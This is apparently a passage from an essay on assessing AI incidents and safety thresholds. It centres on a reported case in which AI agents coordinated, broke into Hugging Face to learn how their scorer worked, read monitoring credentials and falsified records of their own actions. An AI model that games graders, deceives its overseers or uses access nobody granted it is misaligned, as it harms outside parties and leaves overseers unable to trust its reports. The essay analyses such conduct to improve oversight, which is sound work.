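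The end date excluded 19 July, when agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI described these events in its report, which it might not have done if it had only wanted to look good. It also wrote that they did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face, which is a fair reason to leave them out of an investigation of that attack. But the episodes were connected, because some of the agents on 19 July used material that earlier agents had left behind.

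Leaving out 19 July also weakened the evidence about the days in scope. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained access that could have let them edit it. Wijk and colleagues had no transcripts from the 19th, so they could not check whether any agent had edited it.

### Three visits to OpenAI

The investigators first arrived on the evening of 29 July and received about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more, and OpenAI gave them about 200 others and a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The full copy of the board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

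On 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of the broader data they would need to be sure they had seen all the relevant activity. They also offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps in their report. OpenAI accepted, saying that collecting the data would take substantial extra time.

OpenAI had found the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. That is a natural way to look for attackers, but it tends to miss agents that cheated or passed messages without attacking anyone. There were many of these, since about 1,200 agents used the message board and only about 700 of them joined the attack. The search did not clearly favour OpenAI, because it probably made attacking look more typical of the agents than it was but also made the whole episode look smaller.

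During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators estimated how much they were missing. They picked 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written those 15. Only three were in their transcripts. With so few messages, the true share in the transcripts could have been anywhere from about 5% to nearly half. OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and found six of the 15. It also repeated the test with about 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30%. The estimates differed, but both sides found that the investigators had seen well under half of the relevant activity.

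OpenAI invited the outside investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, this time found with a simple search for agents that had interacted with the message board. With the earlier set, and allowing for overlap, they now had about 1,300. OpenAI may just have needed the extra days, as it had said. It also faced the prospect of a published report in which the investigators admitted to seeing less than a third of the activity. Whatever the reason, they had failed to get the data by describing what they wanted, and they got it after measuring how much they were missing.

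After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. On the third, the new material let them follow messages from writer to reader, and they reconstructed projects that had involved hundreds of agents. They also discovered that a name they had taken for a phase of one project belonged to an agent that was one of the main coordinators.

Most importantly, the investigators learned that agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, though they could have missed subtler ones. Better searching partly explains the discovery, since an earlier scan for deception had missed the falsified records. Still, if the investigators had published after their first visit, they would have answered the question about concealment without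 this finding, however fairly they had read their 285 transcripts.

### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI reported that the agents guessed Hugging Face held material that would help with their tasks, including solutions. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI described the agents as trying to find or steal the solutions.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, so a stolen answer key would have helped them little. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had got by cheating. METR and Redwood also told Forlini that the agents hoped to trick the scorer (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

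The distinction affects how worried to be, because a student who steals the answers has cheated in one exam, while one who breaks in to learn how the examiners catch cheats could undermine every later exam too. OpenAI's version is the milder one. The company presented the behaviour as an example of reward hacking, a long-standing problem in which a model earns credit without doing the task as intended.

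The outsiders' evidence is less firm than their conclusion might suggest. They had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Agents could have more than one motive, and the model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that they did not have time to check these labels carefully. They also think many agents in the smaller group may have wanted the transcripts for clues about the scorer.

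The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI described what the agents were looking for, and the outsiders added why the agents wanted it. Elsewhere in its report, OpenAI also acknowledged that models had tried to trick the evaluator.

OpenAI's version may also reflect an early explanation that it never revised. According to The Decoder, the company had already said in July that its agents broke in to steal solutions.

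The reports seem to contradict each other on one point. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different log. Wijk and colleagues could not comment because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. If the two teams had exchanged lists of factual claims beforehand, they might have cleared this up.

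### Tone and quotation

OpenAI's report has a calm tone and calls the attack "an outlier scenario". It quotes one real message from an agent, gives one invented example, and includes none of the agents' reasoning. Forlini noticed that the report omitted the instructions given to the agents and the messages OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier.

The outside investigators quoted agents throughout, including some that were excited to discover one another and some that pressed others to give up their own chance of passing for the good of the group. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the investigators to thirty direct excerpts of reasoning, although their private draft had contained more than 100. The investigators chose the thirty and paraphrased others. Excerpts let readers judge the wording for themselves, but thirty striking ones selected from 1,300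 transcripts can't show what was typical.

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that OpenAI's report lacked self-reflection and found the outsiders' version far more alarming. But thezvi saw the incident as "exactly what has been predicted", and people whose warnings seem to have come true also have a position to defend.

OpenAI called the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents going on the offensive without authorisation, and urged other organisations to prepare for more. OpenAI's report uses harsher language about what the models could do than about why they did it. A company that sells powerful models can more comfortably admit what they are capable of than why they attacked, though a report strongly focused on security might have had the same emphasis anyway.

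These differences may not be due to OpenAI's stake, because the two teams did not review the same record. OpenAI examined months of training and the damage to its own systems, while the outsiders concentrated on one week. OpenAI drew on the outsiders' findings for its analysis, and they edited their report after its feedback, so each side could have moved the other toward its own view. The outsiders also had a stake in future access. A fair test would give both teams the same transcripts and written questions, and collect their answers before either saw the other's draft.

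### Assembling the record

An assessor should begin by listing everything that exists, before anyone decides what is relevant. For an AI test, this means the number of runs on each date, the models involved and where each log is stored. These figures should ideally come from a system built for another purpose, such as scheduling the runs or billing for the computing. OpenAI's tests in July launched at least tens of thousands of agents. The 1,300 transcripts were good for studying the message board, but they can't show how often the other agents misbehaved in ways that didn't involve it.

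The next step is to draw a targeted sample and a random one. A targeted search finds rare, serious cases that a random sample would probably miss. The random sample should come from the records the search did not return, because it is meant to show what the search missed. If an assessor reads 300 of these records and finds no misconduct, the true rate among all of them is probably below 1%. In 50,000 records, that could still mean as many as 500 cases, so the assessor should report this upper limit instead of writing that there were no others.

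Wijk and colleagues did something like this with the message board. The full copy held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million followed the format the agents used for messages. With help from an OpenAI researcher, they examined the other 18.8 million, partly through a random sample, and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. That made it much safer to set those entries aside.

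A log should record every exclusion, including the number of records, who left them out, why, and whether they could change a conclusion. It should also cover accidental losses, such as transcripts that end early, and material that the developer removes before publication. For its November review of Anthropic's risk report, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Readers need both facts because the number of redactions doesn't show how important the removed material was.

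Finally, the assessor should state at the top of the report what was out of scope and who decided that. Jurkovic and colleagues opened their October review by explaining that it was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so readers can tell that it was not an inspection of the company.

### Tracing 100 messages

None of these steps shows whether the developer has handed over everything relevant. One way to check is to compare two records of the same events. In the Hugging Face case, the message board recorded what agents had posted, and the transcripts recorded what each agent had done. If the transcripts were complete, every message on the board should have matched an action in one of them.

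On their third visit, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from 7 to 13 July, ignoring fragments of files. An AI model then searched the transcripts for the point at which an agent had written each message. It found the exact action for 93. For six others it found the likely author but not the action, in some cases because the transcript stopped too early or a system reset had wiped part of it. It could not find an author for the last one. (The report's detailed breakdown adds up to 101, apparently because of a small counting error.)

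Few of the agents that did most of the posting were missing, since 99 of the 100 messages had an author in the set. Only 93 messages had a matching action, so somewhat more of those agents' activity was missing. The investigators concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board and captured a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

The first figure is slightly high, because one failure in 100 could occur by chance even if about 5% were missing. The plausible range for the second is roughly 86% to 97%. A separate estimate suggested that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with this.

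The method samples messages, most of which come from talkative agents, so it can miss agents who rarely post. A larger sample would only partly fix this. The board carried about 63,000 messages from 1,200 agents, or roughly 50 each on average. If 100 agents had posted once each and all their transcripts were missing, they would account for fewer than two messages in every thousand, and a sample of 100 messages would probably include none of theirs. An assessor who wants to know how many agents are missing should list the names on the board and trace a random sample of them.

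Tracing also can't reveal an agent that is missing from both records, and OpenAI supplied both. The investigators noticed no sign that anyone had removed material, but a record from outside the company would allow a stronger check. Hugging Face had such a record, and its forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions during the attack, according to The Decoder. Investigators could pick 100 of these actions at random and look for each in OpenAI's transcripts.

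## Fixing definitions and thresholds before reading

Two assessors with the same complete set of transcripts still have to agree on what to count. Words such as "serious", "contained" and "low risk" are imprecise, so each assessor decides what they mean case by case while reading. An assessor who would like fewer serious incidents can then decide, in good faith, that each doubtful one is not quite serious enough to count.

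In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" in February, and then changed the February rating to "low" too. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi, doubted that anyone had strict definitions of "very low", "low" and "medium". He was inclined to say "medium", but without definitions nobody can show that his rating or Anthropic's is wrong.

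Even a careful definition may not help assessors read logs. In the same report, Anthropic defined misalignment as a property of a computation inside the model. The computation need not be observable, but it has to be able to influence the output, and a reasonable person who fully understood it would have to find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for Claude. This sensibly describes what researchers are looking for, but two assessors with a transcript can't see the computation, so they need a cruder definition based on what the model did, such as whether it used access that nobody had given it.

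Scoring criteria are written rules that assessors agree on before they start reading. They specify what counts as an incident and who is answerable for it. A decision rule sets the total or finding that will trigger an action. People will still argue about both, but they will do so before they know whom the answer favours.

### How the US Army scores failures

During a US weapons test, staff write an incident report whenever something goes wrong, such as a jammed gun or a dead radio. The reports go to a meeting called a scoring conference, where members use agreed definitions of failure to decide whether each incident counts as a failure, how serious it was, and whether the equipment, the crew or something else was responsible.

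The criteria are often yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. The conference charges no failure if the crew abused the equipment, the test conditions were unrealistic, or mechanics found the fault in the inspection before the test or caught it early during scheduled maintenance. If one failure caused another, only the original counts. Members then sort the remaining failures by whether they would have stopped the mission.

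The Army has a written definition of failure even for the trailer that carries Patriot missiles: the trailer fails if it can't do its job on the move or while a crew is setting it up. If the Army had defined a destroyed Scud as plainly, it would have had to decide in advance how to count the sites nobody had searched.

The Army typically gives votes to the office developing the weapon, the office that represents the soldiers who will use it, and an independent evaluator. The testers attend to explain what happened. The contractor has no vote, and the weapons-testing statute bars it from helping to set the criteria for an operational test. The developing office has a stake in a low count, but it must persuade people who will have to use the weapon or sign an evaluation of it.

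Scoring conferences have weaknesses too. Members who meet regularly may concede one incident in exchange for another. Some rules let a conference remove a failure from an adjusted score if members agree that a later modification would have prevented it. The adjusted score is reasonable for predicting how the modified weapon will perform, but it doesn't accurately record what happened in the test, so readers need the original score as well.

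Analysts at IDA, a non-profit institute that advises the Pentagon, say that programmes should write their failure definitions and scoring criteria early but often do so much later. By then, anyone with a stake knows which failures are common and which wording would excuse them.

### Four operator errors

Suppose the Army requires a weapon to average 150 hours between failures, and the weapon fails 10 times in a 1,000-hour test, an average of 100 hours. The developing office argues that four of the failures were operator errors, because the crew skipped a step when starting the weapon. Excluding all four raises the average to 167 hours, so the weapon passes without further testing. Excluding only three would raise it to 143 hours, which is still too low.

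The office may be right, but if the crew skipped the step because the manual explains it badly, the next crew will probably skip it too, and the soldiers' representative has good reason to count the failure against the weapon. A rule written before the test could exclude a failure only when a trained crew following the manual would have avoided it. That wouldn't settle every case, but the members would have a narrower question to argue about than whether the crew was at fault.

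Ten failures are also too few for a precise estimate. Chance alone leaves a 95% range of about 54 to 208 hours, which includes both averages. In a test ten times as long, with 100 failures, the range narrows to about 82 to 123 hours. Excusing four in every ten failures would still raise the average to 167 hours, far outside that range. More testing reduces the effect of luck but not of a lenient rule. A developer with millions of transcripts has a large sample, as in the longer test, so its definitions may affect the count more than luck does.

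"Misconfiguration" is AI testing's closest equivalent to operator error. A scoring conference for AI incidents could attribute an incident to the model, the sandbox, the instructions or an outside partner, and should be able to name more than one. It would need a different membership because an AI developer fills the roles of both the developing office and the contractor. The developer's engineers should explain the logs but not vote. Two outside evaluators and a representative of those affected, such as Hugging Face after the July attack, could vote instead.

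### What "twice as fast" means

The clearest recent dispute over a threshold concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company plans to take as its models become more capable. One threshold covers the automation of research, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it.

One way for Anthropic to reach a capability threshold is to build a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic tests for this partly with CoBench, a set of past internal problems whose causes the model has to diagnose. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate such a model, and its best internal model scored 62.8%. Anthropic had removed the problems that an earlier model solved reliably, which makes high scores harder to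 get. But 62.8% is far enough below 85% that a small change in method would probably not bring the score up to that level.

The other way is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in how fast its models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the old rate. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to still greater acceleration.

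Anthropic says that this differs from doubling its researchers' productivity. The distinction matters because staff told METR in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a figure like that could fit with only a doubling. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on its algorithms. If the algorithms have to supply the whole doubling, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to about ten times, with wide uncertainty, because faster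 research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

A company could truthfully report that AI had sped up its research twofold or tenfold, depending on what it meant by "research". Anthropic's definition settles what the word means, but it doesn't set how sure anyone must be that the doubling has happened.

### Just under two

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, noted that the company was less confident of this than before. METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was slightly below two, and that the company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

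METR used the private report's figures for one leading indicator, an early sign of faster research, to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement of "less than two" was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the gap might be 1.5%, a difference too small for anyone to measure in research progress. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. The two sides therefore held much the same view of the evidence but differed over whether to describe a borderline case as "not yet" or "plausibly yes", and the threshold included no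 rule for choosing.

Anthropic had a reason to prefer "not yet", because it plans to finish several precautions by the time its models reach the threshold, and a later crossing date gives it more time. The precautions include logging all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for threats, and doing ambitious security research. But the wording is weak evidence of a deliberate slant, since Anthropic gave METR the less certain version knowing that METR would publish a review.

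The missing rule could have come from the threshold's purpose. Anthropic called the doubling a "potential early warning" of something far worse, in which AI research becomes self-reinforcing and brings the equivalent of a thousandfold or greater increase in scale within a year. An early warning should come while the danger is still uncertain. On that view, Anthropic should have treated the threshold as met once it privately considered a doubling plausible.

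The objection to such a sensitive rule is that it produces false alarms. If the estimates are vague enough, a doubling will always be plausible, so the rule will always require precautions. One compromise would be to set a probability in advance and require the precautions only when assessors put the chance of a doubling above, say, one in four.

On 6 November Cotra, who was not on METR's project and had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had met the threshold. On 9 November, in the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced in an amended share prospectus that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed from current models.

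These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's August report and METR's review both describe the situation on 15 July, Cotra relied on data up to October, and Anthropic's November statement depends partly on future models. A threshold needs a date as well as a number, because otherwise people can appear to disagree when they are describing different months.

Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof would act late. But a stake can affect a forecast more than it can affect a measurement. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The redactions also removed its forecasts from METR's public report. Anthropic could make the next determination easier to check by giving an outside group a dated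 forecast of each future model's score, then publishing it later alongside the results.

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's stake in November gave it more reason to find that the threshold had been crossed or that it hadn't. Crossing the threshold brings extra work and scrutiny, but investors may like to hear that research is speeding up, and a company selling shares can be sued for leaving out a serious risk.

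### How method moves an estimate across the line

METR also estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, whatever the cause. This is a different quantity from the 1.97, which METR calculated from an early sign in Anthropic's own figures up to July. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and used AECI, its version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. They compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

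Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate of the speedup as 1.9. The estimate depended heavily on the method, including whether to count models that Anthropic used internally but had not released. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI) reports that adding the latest of these models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

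| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Earlier estimate, without the latest internal models | about 1.7 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Range over alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |

Brinsa explains that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR also gave two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

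An assessor could therefore defend publishing 1.4 if they wanted a result below two, or choosing a method near the top of the range if they wanted one above it. The decision rule matters just as much. If the central estimate must reach two, 1.9 falls short. If the whole interval must lie above two, the result falls well short. If the interval only has to include two, Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

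None of these rules would settle whether Anthropic's own threshold has been met, because that also depends on how much of the progress came from automation. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If an assessor credits AI with only 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the figure falls to about 1.7. Anthropic's policy doesn't require this subtraction, since AI need only plausibly explain a substantial part of the rise, but an assessor who wanted a low number could argue for it. The comparison period matters too, because a slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 would make later progress look faster.

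Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises this as developing AI "around twice as quickly" as a year ago. The summary omits the words "well-specified tasks", so a reader could easily take the figure to cover every kind of work.

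METR also had a stake in the result. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR's concern with AI risk could also have biased it towards a high estimate, although Mowshowitz says its team had not expected substantial acceleration. Because METR published the range as well as the central figure, readers who suspect bias in either direction can see how much the result would change with another method.

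When an assessor's stake could affect their choice of method, a good general remedy is to report the result under every reasonable method. The research group Epoch AI did something similar when it examined whether AI progress had sped up. It fitted seven kinds of trend to the data, including a straight line, a line with a break in it and an exponential curve.

But somebody still has to decide which methods are reasonable, and an assessor could fill the list with methods that favour one answer. It would be better for assessors with opposite stakes to each nominate a few before anyone runs them. Readers also shouldn't treat the share of methods above the threshold as a probability, since several may depend on the same doubtful assumption.

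### Writing the rules first

An assessor can start by drafting a definition that readers could apply to a log without guessing at the model's reasoning. For example, an incident might count as serious if an agent used access that nobody had granted it, even if a safeguard stopped the agent. Under that definition, all three readers of the log about the administrator's password would record a serious incident, though they could still disagree about the cause.

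The rules should also give missing evidence its own category. METR found that in an earlier risk report, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as negative.

The next step is to test the definition on old cases whose facts are well known. This definition would miss the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because Claude used a form that was open to the public. The drafters could add a clause about giving false information to people outside the company. Two people should then code perhaps 50 old incidents separately and compare their answers. If they disagree on a fifth of the incidents, the wording probably needs more work.

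Someone with a stake can also use old cases to see which wording would excuse their own side's past incidents. This is a reason for the developer and an outside assessor to agree on the wording.

Once the definitions work, the assessor can pre-register the analysis by giving a dated plan to someone independent before examining the records. The assessor specifies in the plan which records to read, what to exclude, how to merge repeats and what to divide the total by. In Anthropic's July case, a plan like this would have settled in advance whether six runs that hit three organisations counted as six or three. The assessor can still depart from the plan, but readers will be able to see where.

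Pre-registration works less well for incidents than for experiments, because the developer has usually read some of the logs before anyone writes a plan. When there are many records, the assessor can write the rules using a random tenth of them, then register the plan before opening the rest. This won't help with a single dramatic incident that everyone has already discussed. There, the assessor can most usefully register a list of further tests, such as re-running the model with altered evidence, and what each result would mean.

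The plan should also state what would cross the threshold and who has to act. A usable rule is "More than 50 serious incidents in 100,000 runs pauses the release." If the rule said "an unacceptable number of serious incidents" instead, the people who want the release would decide what was acceptable after seeing the count.

Assessors need to be able to answer "insufficient evidence," as GAO did about the Patriot. But a developer that benefits from a delayed finding may welcome that answer, so the rule also needs a default action, such as holding the release until somebody obtains the missing logs.

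Finally, the assessor should log every change to the plan, with its date, author and reason. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the question. It disclosed the change, so readers know why the report doesn't answer the question.

Changes to thresholds need the same treatment. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated research between its February and August reports. Cotra dates the new policy to July, the month the August report's coverage ended. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. A company could report the result under both the old and new wording to show that such a change hadn't affected the answer.

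### Incidents that fit no definition

A serious objection to fixing definitions in advance is that AI systems keep doing things nobody has thought to define. In early 2026, for example, few people would have written a rule about hundreds of agents leaving each other messages on a server meant to supply software packages. A reviewer with a fixed list might have recorded this as minor server misuse and not investigated further.

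Broad definitions help. A rule about using access that nobody granted would have covered the agents' takeover of the server, whatever method they used. It might not have covered the messages that came before, so the criteria also need a category for behaviour that fits nowhere else. Every case in that category should go to the scoring conference and count as serious until the members decide otherwise. If similar cases accumulate, the conference can write a definition for them.

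Deciding when a rule may become more lenient is harder. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold or find a way around it when crossing it seems harmless, and would rather they honoured it and accepted some drawbacks. But Mowshowitz also thinks that if rules could never be relaxed, nobody would dare to write strict ones. Relaxing a rule should require especially strong reasons when a case is pending.

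A workable compromise is to apply a stricter definition at once and a more lenient one only to later incidents. The assessor should then recode earlier incidents under the new definition and publish both counts. If a broader definition raises a year's total from 12 incidents to 30, readers who see only the 30 will think the models have become more dangerous.

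## Keeping irrelevant information from the reader

Even good scoring criteria leave close calls, and an assessor who knows which answer would help them may lean towards it without noticing. One way to prevent this is blind coding, in which the person who assigns each record to a category doesn't know whose system it concerns or which answer anyone wants.

Blind coding does not require disinterested assessors, who are hard to find. Suppose an Anthropic employee codes 100 logs, 25 from Anthropic's models and the rest from three other developers' models. The employee may want Anthropic to look good, but can't favour its models without knowing which logs came from them. The forensic experts in Murrie's experiment could favour a side only because the researchers had told them which side they were working for.

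Blind coding works only if the logs come from several developers, since hiding the developer's name achieves nothing if every log comes from Anthropic. It also does little about a stake that doesn't depend on whose model it is. A critic who wants AI in general to look dangerous can rate every log severely without knowing which developer's model produced it.

### The same patients, assessed twice

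The best evidence on blinding comes from clinical trials in which one assessor knew which treatment each patient had received and another did not. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

Assessors who knew which patients had received the treatment exaggerated its benefit by 36% on average, as measured by the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a bad outcome with and without the treatment. If half the untreated patients do badly and blinded assessors find that 44% of the treated patients do, unblinded assessors with the average exaggeration would report 33%. The treatment would then appear to reduce bad outcomes by 17 percentage points instead of 6.

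The true average could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 57%, and in six of the 21 trials the unblinded assessors were no more favourable than the blinded ones. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using 36% as a correction factor. They think some of the assessors were probably neutral, in which case those with a strong preference were more biased than the average.

In the median trial, changing the verdict on just 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Blinded and unblinded assessors typically disagreed about 22% of patients, but most of those disagreements cancelled out. A developer and an outside evaluator could likewise agree on nearly every log and still reach opposite conclusions about whether a model is safe to release.

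Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors among patients who had received the new treatment, and 18% fewer in the comparison groups. A trial compares the two groups, so much of the shared leniency cancels out. A count of AI incidents usually has no comparison group, so all of the leniency would affect the total.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, found a similar bias when assessors scored patients on a scale, such as one for the severity of wrinkles or angina. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 68%, with a plausible range of 14% to 230%.

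These comparisons are imperfect because in some trials one assessor examined the patient in person while the other looked at photographs, or the two assessments took place at different times. These differences did not clearly affect the results.

### A larger study that found no effect

In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) used much more data and reached a different answer. Their MetaBLIND study covered 1,153 trials. To test the effect of blinding assessors, they took 397 trials whose outcomes depended on judgement and compared those with blinded assessors to those where assessors were not blinded or their blinding was unclear. They found no average difference in estimated treatment effects, and the estimate was precise enough to make an average exaggeration much above 14% unlikely.

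Hróbjartsson was also an author of MetaBLIND, so he helped publish evidence against his earlier finding. The team called the result surprising and recommended that trials keep blinding their assessors until someone repeats the study.

The most likely reason for the conflict is that the studies were designed differently. Hróbjartsson's earlier reviews compared two readings of the same patients, whereas MetaBLIND compared different trials, with different patients and doctors. Trials without blinding may also differ in other ways, such as being less strict about whether patients take the drug, which would make the treatment look weaker and could hide any exaggeration by the assessors. Some blinded assessors also work out which treatment patients received, and published papers often describe blinding poorly.

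On the other hand, MetaBLIND covers ordinary trials. Researchers who have patients assessed twice may do so because they suspect bias, so 36% could be too high for medicine as a whole.

The same-patient studies are more relevant to reading AI logs because they come closest to changing only what the assessor knows. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled both kinds of evidence and concluded that unblinded assessors probably exaggerate benefits. It rated the evidence from same-patient comparisons as moderately certain and the evidence from comparisons between trials as less certain. MetaBLIND is still a good reason not to promise that blinding will change a typical result much.

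### Evidence before context in forensic science

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official inquiry found that circular reasoning contributed to the error, because once examiners had seen Mayfield's print, they began to find its features in the blurred one from Madrid. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory adopted a more linear procedure partly because of this finding.

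*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down its distinctive features before seeing the suspect's print and comparing the two. The examiner may then revise the original analysis, but only within limits, and must record every change.

In 2021 Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the method to forensic work in general. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should see only information relevant to their task, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A pathologist, for example, examines the body before hearing anyone's theory of the death. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turns these criteria into a worksheet for laboratories.

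*Operation makalu air crash* adapts the criteria to another field, identifying crash victims by their teeth. Examiners look at photographs before dental charts because the charts are less objective. Nobody tells them in advance about a distinctive gap the missing person was known to have.

There is good evidence of the problem this method is meant to solve. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a perpetrator's face with three possible matches. They thought the person who had supposedly committed similar crimes looked more like the perpetrator, although the researchers had assigned the criminal histories at random. This doesn't prove that revealing the histories later would have prevented the bias, because examiners who eventually see the context can still be swayed by it. The surer benefit is that everyone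 else can use the examiners' first written judgement to see what the context changed.

### Hidden results in physics

Physicists noticed that new measurements of physical constants fell suspiciously close to published values. Researchers were more likely to discard or revise a result that looked wrong than one that looked right. In *Blind analysis*, MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) describe the remedy that particle physicists and cosmologists developed.

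A colleague or, more often, a computer program alters the data or scrambles the labels. The rest of the team then chooses what to exclude, corrects its software and settles on a method while seeing only the altered results. Before seeing the real results, the team agrees to publish them whatever they are. It can run further analyses afterwards but should label them "post-blind".

Blinding has an advantage over pre-registration, because analysts can adapt to surprises in the data without knowing which choice favours which answer. *Flexible Yet Fair* presents blinding as a complement to pre-registration. Blinding requires at least two parties, one to mask the data and one to analyse it.

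*Muon g-2* (2024) describes a two-stage scheme for hiding results from the analysts in a calculation about the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron. The calculation combines data on more than 50 types of particle reaction. A separate person, the "blinder", holds the secret numbers that shift each type's results by a different amount. When the analysts have finished with every type, the blinder removes the individual shifts but leaves one common to all, so that the analysts can compare the types without learning the answer. The analysts then stop making changes to the method, and the blinder removes the last shift.

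A comparison of several AI models could work in a similar way. A data manager would give every log a random label. Once the coders had finished coding the logs, the manager would tell them which ones came from the same model so that they could look for repeated behaviour. The manager would reveal the models' names only after that.

Hiding the result is less effective for a single count of incidents than for a physics measurement. A physicist's correction can move a measurement up or down, but merging repeated incidents always lowers the count, so an analyst who wants a low number knows what to do without seeing the total. Multiplying the displayed count by a secret number would still stop the analyst from adjusting the rules until the count just passes. If the threshold is 50 and a displayed count of 60 could mean a true count anywhere from 46 to 78, the analyst can't tell whether more merging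 is needed.

### Committees in drug trials

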